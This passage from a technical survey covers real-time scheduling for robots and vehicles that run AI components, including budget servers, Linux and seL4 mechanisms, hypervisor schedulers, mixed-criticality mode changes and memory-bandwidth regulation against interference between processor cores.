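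The arrival rule applies when a component pauses and then resumes. Suppose the planner is allowed 9 ms in every 20 ms. It stops to wait for an image and resumes at 15 ms, with 8 ms of budget left and a deadline at 20 ms. If it kept both values, it would be due 8 ms of processor time in the next 5 ms, which could make other tasks miss their deadlines. Because 8/5 is more than 9/20, the server gives it a new deadline at 35 ms and a full budget. If the planner had resumed with 2 ms left, it could have kept its old deadline, because 2/5 is less than 9/20.

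On one processor, the admission test is a single sum. If every deadline equals its period, EDF can meet all deadlines exactly when

Σ *Q*/*P* ≤ 1

The robot's total of 0.81 passes this test, and the planner's budget could rise to 12.8 ms. If the designers budgeted the two critical tasks at their conservative estimates, however, the planner's budget could be at most 7.6 ms.

The 30 ms planner job again needs four budgets, with deadlines at 20, 40, 60 and 80 ms, so it finishes within 80 ms, as it does with the sporadic server.

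A component may still wait a long time between its turns. Casini and colleagues give the longest gap as 2(*P* − *Q*), which happens when the component gets its time at the start of one period and the end of the next. For the planner, that is 22 ms. Halving both budget and period, to 4.5 ms in every 10 ms, would halve the gap and leave the planner's share unchanged, but the processor would have to switch between tasks more often.

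Components that wait for each other weaken these guarantees. If the planner runs out of budget while it holds a lock on a shared map, the collision check can't read the map until the planner resumes and releases the lock. Casini and colleagues assume that tasks exchange data without blocking each other, which seems a sensible rule for the robot too.

Accelerators cause a related problem. A planner that sends its network to an accelerator pauses mid-job until the result comes back. Engineers often simplify the analysis by counting this pause as processor time. According to Casini and colleagues, Biondi and colleagues showed in 2015 that this shortcut is not valid with the standard hard server, and designed a variant that makes it valid.

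### SCHED_DEADLINE in Linux

Linux has included a constant bandwidth server since 2014 under the name SCHED_DEADLINE. A developer sets a task's runtime (the budget), its period, and a deadline within the period. The Linux kernel documentation's *Deadline Task Scheduling* recommends a runtime at least as long as the task's worst-case execution time if the task must never miss a deadline.

When a task uses up its budget, the kernel throttles it until its current deadline, then adds a new budget and postpones the deadline by one period. The kernel may detect an overrun slightly late, because it updates the remaining budget only at timer ticks or when the task stops running. It subtracts any excess from the next budget, so small overruns don't add up.

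A throttled task keeps its state and later continues where it stopped. This is often wrong for a planner, which would then continue analysing an outdated image. Linux can send the task a signal when it overruns, and a planner could respond by dropping the old image as soon as it can run again.

Another option lets a task use time that other reservations leave unused. The Linux kernel documentation gives an example with two tasks that each have 4 units of time in every 8. One of them stops after 2 units. The kernel waits until time 4 before it reuses the remainder, because the first task could still resume before then and use its share. From time 4, the second task's budget falls at half the normal rate, so that task can run for 6 units on a budget of 4. This suits neural networks, which need large budgets but rarely use them fully. It also makes tests less reliable, because a network that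 always met its deadlines by using extra time may miss them once other tasks become busy.

### Scheduling contexts in seL4

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel for systems with high security and safety requirements. It has a configuration in which processor time is a separate object, the scheduling context, which holds a budget and a period. A thread without a scheduling context can't run. The kernel chooses among ready threads by fixed priority and, as Mignerey and colleagues note, enforces the budgets with sporadic servers.

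When a thread runs out of budget, it normally waits for the next refill, as in Linux. Designers can also register a handler for this event. The kernel then sends the handler a message, and the handler can give the thread more time, reset it or leave it stopped. In the robot, the handler could restart the planner with a new image.

A service can also run on its caller's scheduling context. If the planner calls a map service to calculate a route, the calculation counts against the planner's budget, so the planner can't gain time by passing work to others. But the budget may run out in the middle of the request, leaving the service unavailable to other components. The handler can also deal with this by aborting the request.

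The kernel doesn't check that all the budgets fit together. That is the job of whichever component has the right to set them.

### Several processors

Linux decides whether to accept tasks based on their total utilisation because, according to its documentation, exact tests take too long to run while the system operates. On several processors, this test can't guarantee deadlines if tasks are free to move between processors, even when total utilisation is no greater than the number of processors.

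Suppose a computer with four processors has five tasks to run. One task needs 100 ms in every 100 ms, like a neural network that processes images without a pause. The other four each need 1 ms in every 99 ms. All five together need only 1.04 of the 4 processors. If they all become ready at once, the small tasks have earlier deadlines, so EDF runs them first, one on each processor. The large task starts 1 ms late and finishes at 101 ms, after its deadline. This is called Dhall's effect, and adding processors doesn't prevent it if a small task is added for each new processor.

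A stricter test does guarantee deadlines. If *M* is the number of processors and *U*max the largest share of a processor that any one task needs, EDF meets all deadlines if the total demand is at most

*M* − (*M* − 1) *U*max

If the largest task on a four-processor machine is the robot's planner, which needs 45% of a processor, guaranteed tasks can use a total of up to 2.65 processors. If even one task needs 90%, that limit falls to 1.3. One heavy AI component can therefore make most of the machine unavailable for guaranteed work, although tasks without guarantees can still use the remaining capacity.

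The simpler test still has some value because it limits how late tasks can be. For the example with the 100 ms task, the documentation's formula gives a maximum delay of 249.5 ms, which might be acceptable for a video player but not for a collision check.

Designers can avoid the problem by fixing each task to one processor, so that the single-processor test applies on each one. This can waste capacity, because three tasks that each need 60% of a processor don't fit on two processors, although their total is only 180%. Splitting one reservation across two processors can help, but the pieces then need deadlines shorter than their periods. Casini and colleagues designed three versions of the server for such cases. Other servers let tasks move between processors and still provide a guarantee. Baruah, Goossens and Lipari proposed one and proved it correct in *Implementing constant-bandwidth servers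 upon multiprocessor platforms*.

### What open-source hypervisors provide

Vehicles and robots often use a hypervisor to separate a real-time operating system from Linux. The hypervisor divides processor time between whole virtual machines, so its scheduler determines how well they are isolated. Mignerey and colleagues examined 24 candidates and selected four with open code and active development: Bao, Xen, ACRN and Xvisor. They read the source code as it stood on 20 October 2026 and found ten scheduling methods. They did not run the hypervisors or take measurements.

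The table compares nine of the methods on the same example, omitting the tenth, which assigns whole cores. In the example, a control component needs 3 ms in every 10 ms, an input-handling component needs 1 ms whenever an event arrives, and two background components always have work to do. In a second version, the first control job takes 8 ms instead of 3 ms. The table shows how long the input-handling component waits after its first event.

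| Scheduler | Hypervisor | How it divides time | Normal wait | Wait during overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARINC 653 | Xen | Fixed windows | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| RTDS | Xen | Budgets and deadlines | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| IORR | ACRN | Turns, with waking components first | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Credit2 | Xen | Weighted shares | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| BVT | ACRN | Weighted shares | 3 ms | 5 ms |
| Credit | Xen | Weighted shares, with a boost on waking | 1 ms | 6 ms |
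| Priority | ACRN | Two priority levels | 1 ms | 6 ms |
| PRR | Xvisor | Priorities, then turns | 1 ms | 6 ms |
| PRM | Xvisor | Priorities, then shortest period | 1 ms | 6 ms |

The four methods at the bottom pass the whole 5 ms overrun on to the input component. Under IORR, the control component misses both of its deadlines even without an overrun, despite IORR's good result in this table. Only ARINC 653 and RTDS contain the overrun and also meet the control deadlines in normal operation.

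The overrunning component in this test has the highest priority, so the results apply to the robot, where the planner has a higher priority than the collision check. They don't show that a low-priority planner could delay a high-priority controller.

None of the ten methods lets designers label a component as critical, so designers have to express criticality indirectly through windows, budgets, caps or priorities. The methods also don't support mode changes. Researchers have studied them for years, but little of that work seems to have reached these hypervisors.

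There is also little admission control. Xen's ARINC 653 scheduler checks that the windows fit into the frame. RTDS has had a test of total demand since September 2026, but only in the development version and with the weakness described above for several processors. The other time-sharing schedulers accept any total demand, so designers could configure a robot that needs 107% of its processor without getting an error.

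The code also differs from the documentation in several places. BVT, ACRN's default scheduler, is designed to let urgent components run sooner, but the code for that feature is missing. In PRM, a component with a shorter period should interrupt one of equal priority with a longer period, but it doesn't. Xvisor silently changes inconsistent timing settings instead of rejecting them, and the code of its PRM scheduler hasn't changed since 2015. Credit depends surprisingly heavily on chance. In the normal example, shifting its internal clock by 1 ms makes the control component miss both deadlines.

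Mignerey and colleagues checked their schedules with a computer model built from their own reading of the code, so a misreading would appear in both the schedules and the model. Their findings about missing features are easier to trust because readers can check the lines they cite. The waiting times are less certain until someone measures them on a running system, where switching between components also takes time.

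They also apply their results to a car with chassis control, a driver-assistance system with bursts of camera processing, and an entertainment system. They recommend RTDS, with a reservation for chassis control and an option that lets the other two systems use leftover time. RTDS doesn't divide this leftover time in any fixed proportion, so the entertainment system could slow down the camera processing. If the driver-assistance system matters more, it needs its own reservation, sized for its average demand.

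Such a configuration requires someone who knows every component's demands, and Mignerey and colleagues assume that a single designer does. But Yen and colleagues write that in robotics, customers and system integrators change the software and its settings after delivery, often without knowing much about scheduling. A reservation would still stop a new, slower planner from taking the collision check's time. But the planner might then miss most of its own deadlines, and someone would have to notice and recalculate the budgets.

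## Dropping less critical work when time runs short

With the planner capped at 9 ms, the robot's collision check meets its deadline as long as the two critical tasks stay within their own budgets. The check's budget is 8 ms, but a conservative estimate of its running time is 16 ms, and a certifier may ask for proof that it finishes on time even if it takes that long. The processor can't allow for a 16 ms check and also guarantee the planner 9 ms in every 20 ms. Mixed-criticality scheduling therefore guarantees the planner its time only while the critical tasks stay within their ordinary budgets. If one of them runs longer, the system takes time away from the planner.

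### One task, several estimates

In *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (2007), Vestal applied his observation about cautious estimates by giving each task several worst-case execution times, one for each level of assurance. For a low level, engineers might use the longest time seen in tests of normal operation, and for a higher level, the longest time seen in tests designed to provoke slow runs. For the highest level, they might analyse the paths through the code and count processor cycles.

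To check whether a task meets its deadline, Vestal used estimates that match the criticality of that task. The worst-case response time of task *i* is then

*R*ᵢ = Σ ⌈*R*ᵢ/*T*ⱼ⌉ *C*ⱼ(*L*ᵢ)

where the sum covers task *i* itself and all tasks with higher priority, *L*ᵢ is the criticality of task *i*, and *C*ⱼ(*L*ᵢ) is the execution time of task *j* as estimated at that level. Apart from the choice of estimates, this is the usual formula for fixed priorities.

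The planner's deadline therefore depends only on ordinary estimates, so engineers can show that the planner is normally on time without setting aside 16 ms for the collision check. The collision check's deadline depends on conservative estimates for every task that can delay it, including the planner, which has no such estimate. Vestal pointed out that avionics engineers obtain these estimates through enforcement. If the operating system reliably stops a task at its budget, that budget is a dependable upper limit even for code that nobody has examined closely.

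Vestal tested the idea on data from three avionics systems and calculated how far all execution times could grow before a task might miss a deadline. The new analysis alone raised this growth factor by 11% for one system and by 2% for the other two. The engineers who built these systems hadn't recorded several execution-time estimates per task, so Vestal constructed them from the longest measured times and the enforced budgets. He called the results suggestive but not conclusive.

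### No order of priorities works

*Response-Time Analysis for Mixed Criticality Systems* (Baruah, Burns and Davis, 2011) compared two ways of combining Vestal's estimates with enforcement. The simpler one caps each task at the estimate for its own criticality level. In the robot, a planner job gets at most 9 ms and a collision check at most 16 ms.

With caps alone, the robot fails the test however its tasks are prioritized. Checking this only requires trying each task in last place, because the lowest-priority task's response time depends on which tasks are above it but not on their order.

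| Task in last place | Work to finish by its deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Motor control | 28 ms | 10 ms |
| AI planner | 21 ms | 20 ms |
| Collision check | 58 ms | 50 ms |

The 58 ms consists of the collision check's own 16 ms, five motor-control jobs of 3 ms each and three planner jobs of 9 ms each. In this order, the check could take 76 ms to finish, because more jobs become ready while it waits.

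The planner's figure uses ordinary budgets because the planner only needs a guarantee for normal operation. Its own 9 ms, two motor-control jobs of 2 ms each and a collision check of 8 ms add up to 21 ms, which is 1 ms too much. The planner would finish after 23 ms, because a third motor-control job becomes ready at 20 ms.

### Adaptive mixed criticality

The second method, adaptive mixed criticality (AMC), adds a mode change. The system starts in normal mode and runs the ready task with the highest priority, while a timer measures how long each job has executed. If a job reaches its ordinary budget without finishing, the system switches to high-criticality mode, in which only critical tasks run. Baruah and colleagues did not settle on a rule for returning to normal mode, but suggested doing so when no critical job is active.

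Engineers have to check both modes and the change between them, because a system can meet every deadline in either mode and still miss one during the change. In the equations below, LO marks ordinary estimates and HI marks conservative ones. In normal mode, every task must meet its deadline with ordinary estimates:

*R*ᵢ(LO) = *C*ᵢ(LO) + Σ ⌈*R*ᵢ(LO)/*T*ⱼ⌉ *C*ⱼ(LO)

The sum covers all higher-priority tasks. With motor control first, the planner second and the collision check last, the response times are 2, 13 and 34 ms.

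Once the system has settled into high-criticality mode, only critical tasks count:

*R*ᵢ(HI) = *C*ᵢ(HI) + Σ ⌈*R*ᵢ(HI)/*T*ⱼ⌉ *C*ⱼ(HI)

Here the sum covers only the higher-priority critical tasks. The collision check takes at most 25 ms, which is its own 16 ms plus three motor-control jobs of 3 ms each.

A collision check that is under way when the mode changes takes longer, because planner jobs may already have delayed it. Its response time is at most

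*R*ᵢ\* = *C*ᵢ(HI) + Σ ⌈*R*ᵢ\*/*T*ⱼ⌉ *C*ⱼ(HI) + Σ ⌈*R*ᵢ(LO)/*T*ₖ⌉ *C*ₖ(LO)

The first sum covers higher-priority critical tasks *j*, and the second covers higher-priority tasks *k* of low criticality. The second sum contains *R*ᵢ(LO), which limits how long the less critical tasks can interfere. If the system stays in normal mode, the collision check finishes within 34 ms. If the check is still running after 34 ms, the mode must have changed, so no planner job can start after that time. At most two planner jobs can therefore delay the check:

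16 + 5 × 3 + 2 × 9 = 49

The check meets its 50 ms deadline, and the other tasks meet theirs in the modes where they have a guarantee. The margin is thin, since the conservative estimate for the check could rise only from 16 to 17 ms before a deadline might be missed.

Suppose that all three tasks become ready together, motor control stays within its 2 ms and the collision check needs 16 ms. At 34 ms, the check has used its 8 ms without finishing, so the system changes mode. It discards the planner job that becomes ready at 40 ms, and the check finishes at 44 ms. Without the mode change, that planner job would run first and the check would finish at 55 ms, which is too late.

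The 49 ms figure is a conservative bound. A more precise method in the same paper checks each moment at which the change could happen, but lowers the robot's result by only 1 ms. Burns and Davis consider the simple calculation sufficient in most cases.

Baruah and colleagues proved that AMC can schedule every set of tasks that caps alone can. They also tested randomly generated sets of 20 tasks, about half of them critical, with conservative estimates twice as long as ordinary ones. AMC passed considerably more sets than caps alone, and giving critical tasks the highest priorities did worst. Real tasks may have different periods and estimates, so these tests are better evidence for how the methods rank than for how much a particular system would gain.

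AMC needs only a way to measure execution time and a switch that disables the less critical tasks. Burns and Davis describe implementations in the programming language Ada, in an ordinary real-time operating system and on Linux without changes to the kernel. But the open-source hypervisors that Mignerey and colleagues examined don't support mode changes, so developers would have to add that support themselves.

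### Slices and virtual deadlines

Vestal also tested an older technique, period transformation, that can make a mode change unnecessary. It cuts a critical task into short slices, so the task can have a high priority without blocking others for long. In the robot, the operating system could give the collision check up to 3.2 ms in every 10 ms and give the planner the lowest priority. The check would get its 16 ms in five slices and finish within 46.2 ms. In normal operation, the planner would wait for at most 4 ms of motor control and 6.4 ms of collision checking, so it would finish within 19.4 ms.

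For two of the three avionics systems, slicing combined with the new analysis raised Vestal's growth factor by 42% and 59%. The third system's factor stayed at 11%. But slicing makes the processor switch between tasks more often, and a task may be holding a lock when its slice ends. If the less critical tasks have very short periods, the slices have to be very short too. For the robot, slicing looks simpler than a mode change, provided the extra switching takes less than the 0.6 ms the planner has to spare.

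Earliest-deadline-first scheduling (EDF) needs a different solution because it ignores criticality. Baruah and Vestal, in *Schedulability analysis of sporadic tasks with multiple criticality specifications* (2008), give an example with a critical task that needs 2 units of time in every 4 and a less critical one that normally needs 2 in every 7. If the less critical task needs 5 units instead, EDF still finishes it before starting the critical task's second job, because the less critical task's deadline is earlier. That leaves the critical job only 1 of the 2 units it needs before its deadline. Fixed-priority scheduling avoids this if the critical task has the higher priority.

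A cap on the less critical task would also avoid this, but it doesn't help when a critical job starts late in its period and then needs the time in its conservative estimate. EDF with virtual deadlines (EDF-VD) therefore runs critical jobs earlier. In normal mode, it multiplies their deadlines by a factor *x* below 1 to leave time for an overrun before the real deadline. When an overrun occurs, the system drops the less critical tasks and restores the real deadlines.

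If deadlines equal periods, a simple test for EDF-VD has two conditions:

*U*low + *U*crit(LO)/*x* ≤ 1

*x* *U*low + *U*crit(HI) ≤ 1

*U*low is the share of the processor that the less critical tasks need, and *U*crit is the share that the critical tasks need under ordinary (LO) or conservative (HI) estimates. The first condition covers normal mode, and the second covers the time after an overrun. For the robot, *U*low is 0.45, and *U*crit is 0.36 under the ordinary estimates and 0.62 under the conservative ones. With *x* = 0.7, the two sums are about 0.96 and 0.94, so both conditions hold. Motor control gets a virtual deadline of 7 ms, and the collision check gets one of 35 ms.

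Burns and Davis report a speed-up factor of 4/3 for EDF-VD. If any method can schedule a set of tasks with two criticality levels on a given processor, EDF-VD can do so on a processor that is a third faster. Other versions choose a separate deadline-scaling factor for each task, which can fit in more work but makes the calculation harder.

### Caps protect against the planner, mode changes against the critical tasks

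A cap is enough to contain a low-criticality AI component such as the planner, even if it gets stuck in a loop. When a critical task runs longer than its ordinary estimate, a mode change gives it more time by dropping less critical work.

The original AMC doesn't distinguish between these cases. Any job that reaches its ordinary budget triggers the change, including a low-criticality one. If the robot also ran speech recognition and data logging at low criticality, a stuck planner would shut both down. Designers can prevent this by capping each low-criticality task and letting only critical tasks trigger the change. The calculation for normal mode still holds, because the planner never uses more than its 9 ms.

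If the AI component is itself critical, its overruns can cause less critical work to be dropped. Suppose the robot's designers replace the collision check with a neural network that keeps the same rating and the same two estimates. If one run in 100 takes longer than 8 ms, the system changes mode every 5 seconds on average, and the planner may lose a job each time. If one run in a million does, the system changes mode about every 14 hours. The planner's reliability now depends on how accurately the network's running time was estimated.

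An attacker who feeds the collision network input that slows it on every frame could keep the planner switched off much of the time without touching the planner. The same input would do less harm if the network were a low-criticality component with a cap, because only the network's own output would be late. Designers therefore have a reason not to give an AI component a high criticality rating just to secure its processor time.

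Neither protection helps if a critical task exceeds its conservative estimate. If the network takes 20 ms and the calculation covers only 16, the system needs another response, such as stopping the check at 16 ms and halting the arm.

### Criticality and importance

The mode change drops low-criticality work on the assumption that it is the right work to drop. Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* (2013), objected that criticality in safety standards doesn't measure importance. Safety integrity levels guide how rigorously engineers develop a function. A function with a high level might cause harm if its result is wrong but none if it is late.

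A task's importance can also change while a system operates. Graydon and Bate describe a combat drone that enters a dogfight, where fast vision and control become more important and automatic de-icing becomes less so. The dogfight does not make the drone's engineers more confident in the execution times of its vision software. Graydon and Bate therefore recommend separate terms for the importance of a deadline and for confidence in a time estimate, which Vestal's model combines in a single level.

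Burns and Davis report a similar argument about ISO 26262 from Esper, Nelissen and colleagues (2015), in *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?*, and from Ernst and Di Natale. The standard considers how likely a failure is as well as how severe, so a function whose failure would be severe can have a low level because it is very unlikely to fail. Dropping this function to save one with a higher level and milder consequences makes matters worse.

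ISO 26262 also allows engineers to build a high-criticality function from several lower-criticality components with different designs. The function's safety then depends on all of them being available. A scheduler that chooses what to drop based only on each component's own criticality might drop one of them and leave the function without its backup.

One response is to rank tasks by importance separately from criticality. Engineers then use criticality to choose the time estimates for the proof, and the system drops the least important tasks first. Burns and Davis describe schemes that work this way, and another that uses a graph to specify which tasks the system may drop when a particular critical task overruns. With such a graph, an overrun of the collision check might stop data logging but leave the planner running.

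This seems to answer the objection, but engineers then have to work out what happens when each component stops, and in which situations. The robot's planner can be dropped first only if something else can bring the arm to a safe halt. Graydon and Bate heard in confidence of developers who let high-level functions depend on input from low-level ones. The high-level functions had to tolerate missing input until the low-level task restarted. That arrangement can work with a mode change only if the outage is no longer than the designers expected.

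### Degraded service

Burns and Davis add that, under the safety standards, designers can't simply drop less critical functions. Engineers who rated the planner less critical still expect it to work, and so do its users.

Burns and Davis give two replies. The first is that the mode change can be purely an assumption in the proof. A highly reliable system should stay in normal mode for its whole life, and the calculation only has to show that the critical tasks would be safe if it left that mode. This is plausible for a flight-control program with well-tested timing, but much less convincing for a system with a critical neural network, which may well exceed its ordinary budget in service.

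Second, the proof limits how much less critical tasks may interfere, and a system can let them use anything within that limit. It can let jobs finish once they have started. In the robot, this adds nothing to the 49 ms, which already include two complete planner jobs. The system can also run tasks less often, give them less time per job, lower their priorities, move them to another processor, or guarantee them only some of their deadlines.

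In the robot, running the planner half as often is enough. Suppose that after an overrun the system leaves at least 40 ms between the starts of planner jobs instead of 20, while still giving each job 9 ms. The last planner job before the change becomes ready before 34 ms, and the next has to wait 40 ms from then. No more than two planner jobs can delay the collision check that is under way, so its limit remains 49 ms. Later checks take at most 37 ms, even if the critical tasks keep needing all the time in their conservative estimates. The robot plans more slowly for a while, but the planner keeps running.

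The designers still have to check that the slower output is good enough. A planner that updates every 40 ms may be safe only if the arm also moves more slowly.

Isolation between components can limit the loss further. Burns and Davis describe a design by Easwaran and colleagues in which a component that overruns first reduces its own less critical work, and only a larger overrun affects the rest of the system. If the collision checker also produced a display for the operator, it could stop updating the display before taking any time from the planner. This would also reduce the unfairness of one supplier's software losing time because of another's poor estimate.

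### Larger estimates and confidence

Vestal's model assumes that engineers can be more confident in a larger estimate of a task's worst-case execution time. Graydon and Bate agree that this almost certainly holds when the smaller estimate is the longest measured time and the larger one comes from a sound static analysis. A sound analysis with correct inputs can't give a time below the true worst case, which measurement can miss.

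A larger execution-time estimate does not always deserve more trust, because it may come from an analysis tool whose makers have tested it less thoroughly. The overrun probability from a statistical method also doesn't account for situations missing from the measurements.

In Vestal's own data, margins did not always rise with criticality. In one of the three avionics systems, the budgets of tasks at the highest level were 15% to 19% above their longest measured times. The only task at the second-lowest level had a margin of 53%, and some at the lowest level had more than 40%. This suggests that engineers had reasons other than criticality for choosing their margins. It doesn't refute Vestal's claim about several estimates for the same code, because these tasks run different programs.

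Graydon and Bate themselves offer a partial solution. If the more trustworthy method gives the lower figure, engineers can use that figure as both the ordinary and the conservative estimate. The system stays safe, but the mode change then has no benefit for that task.

For a critical neural network on an accelerator, engineers may have no trustworthy way to bound the running time, because both the ordinary and the conservative estimates have to come from measurements. Doubling an ordinary budget of 8 ms to get a conservative one of 16 ms would satisfy the equations, but it wouldn't show that the network always finishes within 16 ms.

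Work on other processor cores adds to the uncertainty because it can slow a task down through shared hardware. Davis and Bate, in *Mixed Criticality on Multi-cores Accounting for Resource Stress and Resource Sensitivity* (2022), account for this slowdown by describing how much each task stresses the shared hardware and how sensitive it is to stress from others. Their four scheduling schemes protect the deadlines of critical tasks even if less critical ones misbehave, as long as these descriptions are accurate.

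### Tolerating small overruns

Even a brief overrun triggers the mode change in AMC. Burns, Davis and colleagues argue in *Robust Mixed-Criticality Systems* that a system should tolerate occasional overruns and reduce its service only after more severe ones. The simplest way to do this is to use the spare time that the original budgets leave.

In the robot, the system can let the collision check run for 14 ms instead of 8 ms before changing mode. The check then takes up to 40 ms in normal mode, and still only two planner jobs can delay it, so the limit after a mode change stays at 49 ms. The planner's response time doesn't change either, because the planner has a higher priority than the check.

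This makes a large difference if the collision check is a neural network. Suppose one run in 100 exceeds 8 ms and, as in the earlier exceedance curve example, overruns become ten times rarer with every additional 2.3 ms. Raising the threshold to 14 ms would make them about 400 times rarer, so the system would change mode about every half hour instead of every 5 seconds, without a faster processor or a new network. The effect would be weaker if overruns came in bursts.

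Designers can find such thresholds before deployment by repeating the calculation with gradually larger budgets. Other methods adjust budgets during operation. Mendes and colleagues trained their small network for a similar purpose, and Burns and Davis describe a controller that corrects future budgets after small overruns. A fixed threshold is easier to verify, so it seems sensible to use up that spare time first.

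### Returning to normal

Some early models never returned to normal mode. Graydon and Bate doubted that any task could be so unimportant that it need never run again after one brief overload. They asked designers to state exactly when dropped tasks restart.

The system usually waits until the processor is idle before returning to normal mode. No delayed work remains then, so the calculation for normal mode applies again from the start. The robot reaches this point quickly. The collision check has the lowest priority of the tasks still running, so the processor becomes idle as soon as the check finishes. In the earlier example, the system would return to normal mode at 44 ms, and the next planner job would start on schedule at 60 ms.

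A busier system may take much longer to become idle, and one with several processors may never have them all idle at once. Burns and Davis describe an alternative for that case. The system waits until the highest-priority critical task has no unfinished job, then does the same for each lower-priority critical task in turn. If another overrun occurs in the meantime, it starts again with the highest-priority one.

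In simulated scenarios, the bailout protocol, by Bate and colleagues, returned the system to normal much faster than waiting for an idle processor. The protocol counts the extra time a critical job takes as debt. The debt shrinks when jobs finish early or the system skips less critical ones. When it reaches zero and one further condition holds, all tasks can run again. A later version lets less critical jobs use idle time during the bailout instead of aborting them.

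Research on reducing these interruptions has continued. The final edition of Burns and Davis's review (February 2026) adds a section on publications from 2022 to 2025. One newer version of AMC keeps the simple response-time test but changes the rules at run time, so the system enters the degraded mode less often and spends less time in it.

Restoring an AI component too quickly can cause problems. A planner that has missed several images may need time to rebuild its picture of the surroundings, and its first outputs after restarting could be poor. If a crowded scene keeps slowing the collision network, the system might also switch the planner off and on many times a minute. Keeping the planner at its reduced rate until the network has stayed within its budget for a few seconds would make the system steadier, but it would also slow planning after an isolated overrun.

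## Limiting memory bandwidth, caches and accelerators

The guarantees in the last two sections assume that a job takes no longer when other cores are busy. Suppose the robot gets a second core and its designers move the planner there. All three tasks still fetch data through the last-level cache, a large on-chip cache that the cores share, and from the same memory chips. If the planner floods these with requests, a collision check that normally needs 8 ms could take several times as long and miss its deadline, even though every task kept to its processor budget.

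### How cores slow each other down

A cache has limited space, so a neural network's data can push out data that the collision check will soon need again. The check then has to wait for main memory, which is much slower. A cache also has a limited number of entries for tracking pending memory requests. If one core's requests fill them all, the cache blocks completely and the other cores have to wait too.

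*Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* (2019) found that attacking programs on the other cores of a Raspberry Pi 3 could slow a program by a factor of up to 346. The newer Raspberry Pi 4 withstood simple attackers that read or wrote large arrays in order. But *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2020) found that attackers designed around the layout of the memory could still slow a program by a factor of up to 28 on that board, and up to 25 on an Odroid-XU4.

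The layout matters because memory chips consist of banks that work in parallel, while each bank can have only one row of data open at a time. Switching to a different row in the same bank takes about 60 ns. If every request needs a new row in the same bank, the memory delivers one 64-byte cache line every 60 ns:

64 bytes / 60 ns ≈ 1,067 MB/s

Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026) call this the guaranteed bandwidth in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*. They measured only 1,042 MB/s on a Jetson AGX Orin, a robotics and vehicle board with a peak bandwidth of 204.8 GB/s. Guaranteed bandwidth has hardly changed over several generations of memory, because newer chips gain speed mainly by using more banks at once.

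An attacker can do a lot of damage with little traffic by sending it all to one memory bank. Suppose a program sends eight requests at the same time, one to each of eight banks, and can't continue until all of them are complete. If an attacker spreads eight requests evenly across the banks, they delay the program by one step. If the attacker sends all eight to one bank, they may delay it by eight steps.

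The measurements fit this explanation. On a Raspberry Pi 5, three attacking cores that wrote to a single bank slowed a memory-heavy program on the fourth core by a factor of 88, although they wrote less than 440 MB/s in total. Attackers that read from all banks used the most bandwidth but slowed the program least.

Ordinary programs spread their requests over many banks, so a buggy planner would probably do less damage than one an attacker controls. In a simulation of a different four-core chip, Sullivan and colleagues found a slowdown of about 2.1 times when the other cores read from all banks and 6.2 times when they wrote to only one. A designer who wants a guarantee still has to plan for the larger slowdown.

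### A memory budget for each core

MemGuard, which Heechul Yun and colleagues introduced in 2013, applies the idea of a processor reservation to memory traffic. Each core gets a budget of memory accesses per period. Chen, Yun and Mancuso (2026), in *Revisiting MemGuard Overhead*, describe how it works:

1. At the start of a period, MemGuard sets a hardware counter in the core to overflow after the permitted number of accesses.
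2. The counter advances whenever the core's requests miss the last-level cache and go to memory.
3. When the counter overflows, it triggers an interrupt. The operating system then runs a high-priority thread that keeps the core busy with calculations, so nothing else on that core can use memory.
4. At the start of the next period, a timer interrupt restores the budget and ends the pause.

Suppose the planner's core is limited to fetching 320 MB/s. With 64-byte cache lines, that is 5 million lines per second, or a budget of 5,000 lines per 1 ms period. If the core can fetch 3.2 GB/s without a limit, it may use up its budget in the first 0.1 ms and pause for the remaining 0.9 ms.

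The planner can then fetch at most 6.4 MB in its 20 ms period. A network that reads 10 MB of weights from memory for each image would need about 31 ms per image, however much processor time it had. Designers therefore have to choose the processor-time and memory-bandwidth budgets together. They should also keep critical tasks off the planner's core, because the pause stops every task on that core.

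*ETM²* (Zuepke, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 ms as the typical period for MemGuard. Shorter periods limit bursts more tightly but require more interrupts. The developers of MemPol, a competing regulator, had reported that a 32 µs period made a test program take 1.79 times as long, even though the program never exceeded its budget. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the program had been running on the core that handled the timer for all the others. With a newer version of MemGuard, in which every core has its own timer, the program took only 1.09 times as long. Yun has an interest in this result, but Chen and Mancuso helped develop MemPol, which makes the correction more credible.

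A fixed cap wastes bandwidth when other cores need little. MemGuard can lend one core's unused budget to another, or let cores continue after all of them have used up their budgets. Both options sped up memory-heavy programs in tests by Chen and colleagues. A planner that relies on this extra bandwidth may run late when the other cores get busy, as it may with borrowed processor time.

MemPol avoids interrupts on the regulated cores by having a separate processor read their counters every few microseconds and halt cores through their debugging interface. However, a burst between two readings can exceed the budget. ETM² uses the tracing hardware inside Arm cores to count accesses and trigger an interrupt as soon as the budget runs out, so it can enforce periods of a few microseconds without missing bursts between readings. The Nvidia Orin lacks the interrupt signal that ETM² needs. Manufacturers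 also usually disable this debugging and tracing hardware in finished products, because software could use it to bypass the operating system's protections.

### How large a safe budget can be

These regulators count accesses regardless of which bank they go to, so a safe budget has to assume that they all hit the same bank. Sullivan and colleagues had to limit three cores of their simulated chip to 53 MB/s to keep a program on the fourth core from slowing down by more than about 10%. The planner's 320 MB/s would be about six times too high.

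Sullivan and colleagues propose a separate count for each bank. With eight banks and the same 53 MB/s limit for each, the three cores could use up to 424 MB/s if they spread their traffic evenly. Ordinary programs on the restricted cores ran 5.74 times faster on average than under a single total limit. Protection was slightly weaker when attackers wrote to all the banks, with a slowdown of 13% instead of 3%.

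This regulator needs new hardware, which increased the simulated chip's area by less than 0.5% but lowered its maximum clock frequency by 3%. On existing boards, software can sometimes give components separate banks instead, if the developers know which address bits select the bank. On the Raspberry Pi 5, the older default setting uses four address bits directly to select the bank. The Orin combines many address bits to select one of its 256 banks, so Sullivan and colleagues had to work out the scheme from timing measurements.

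### Dividing the cache

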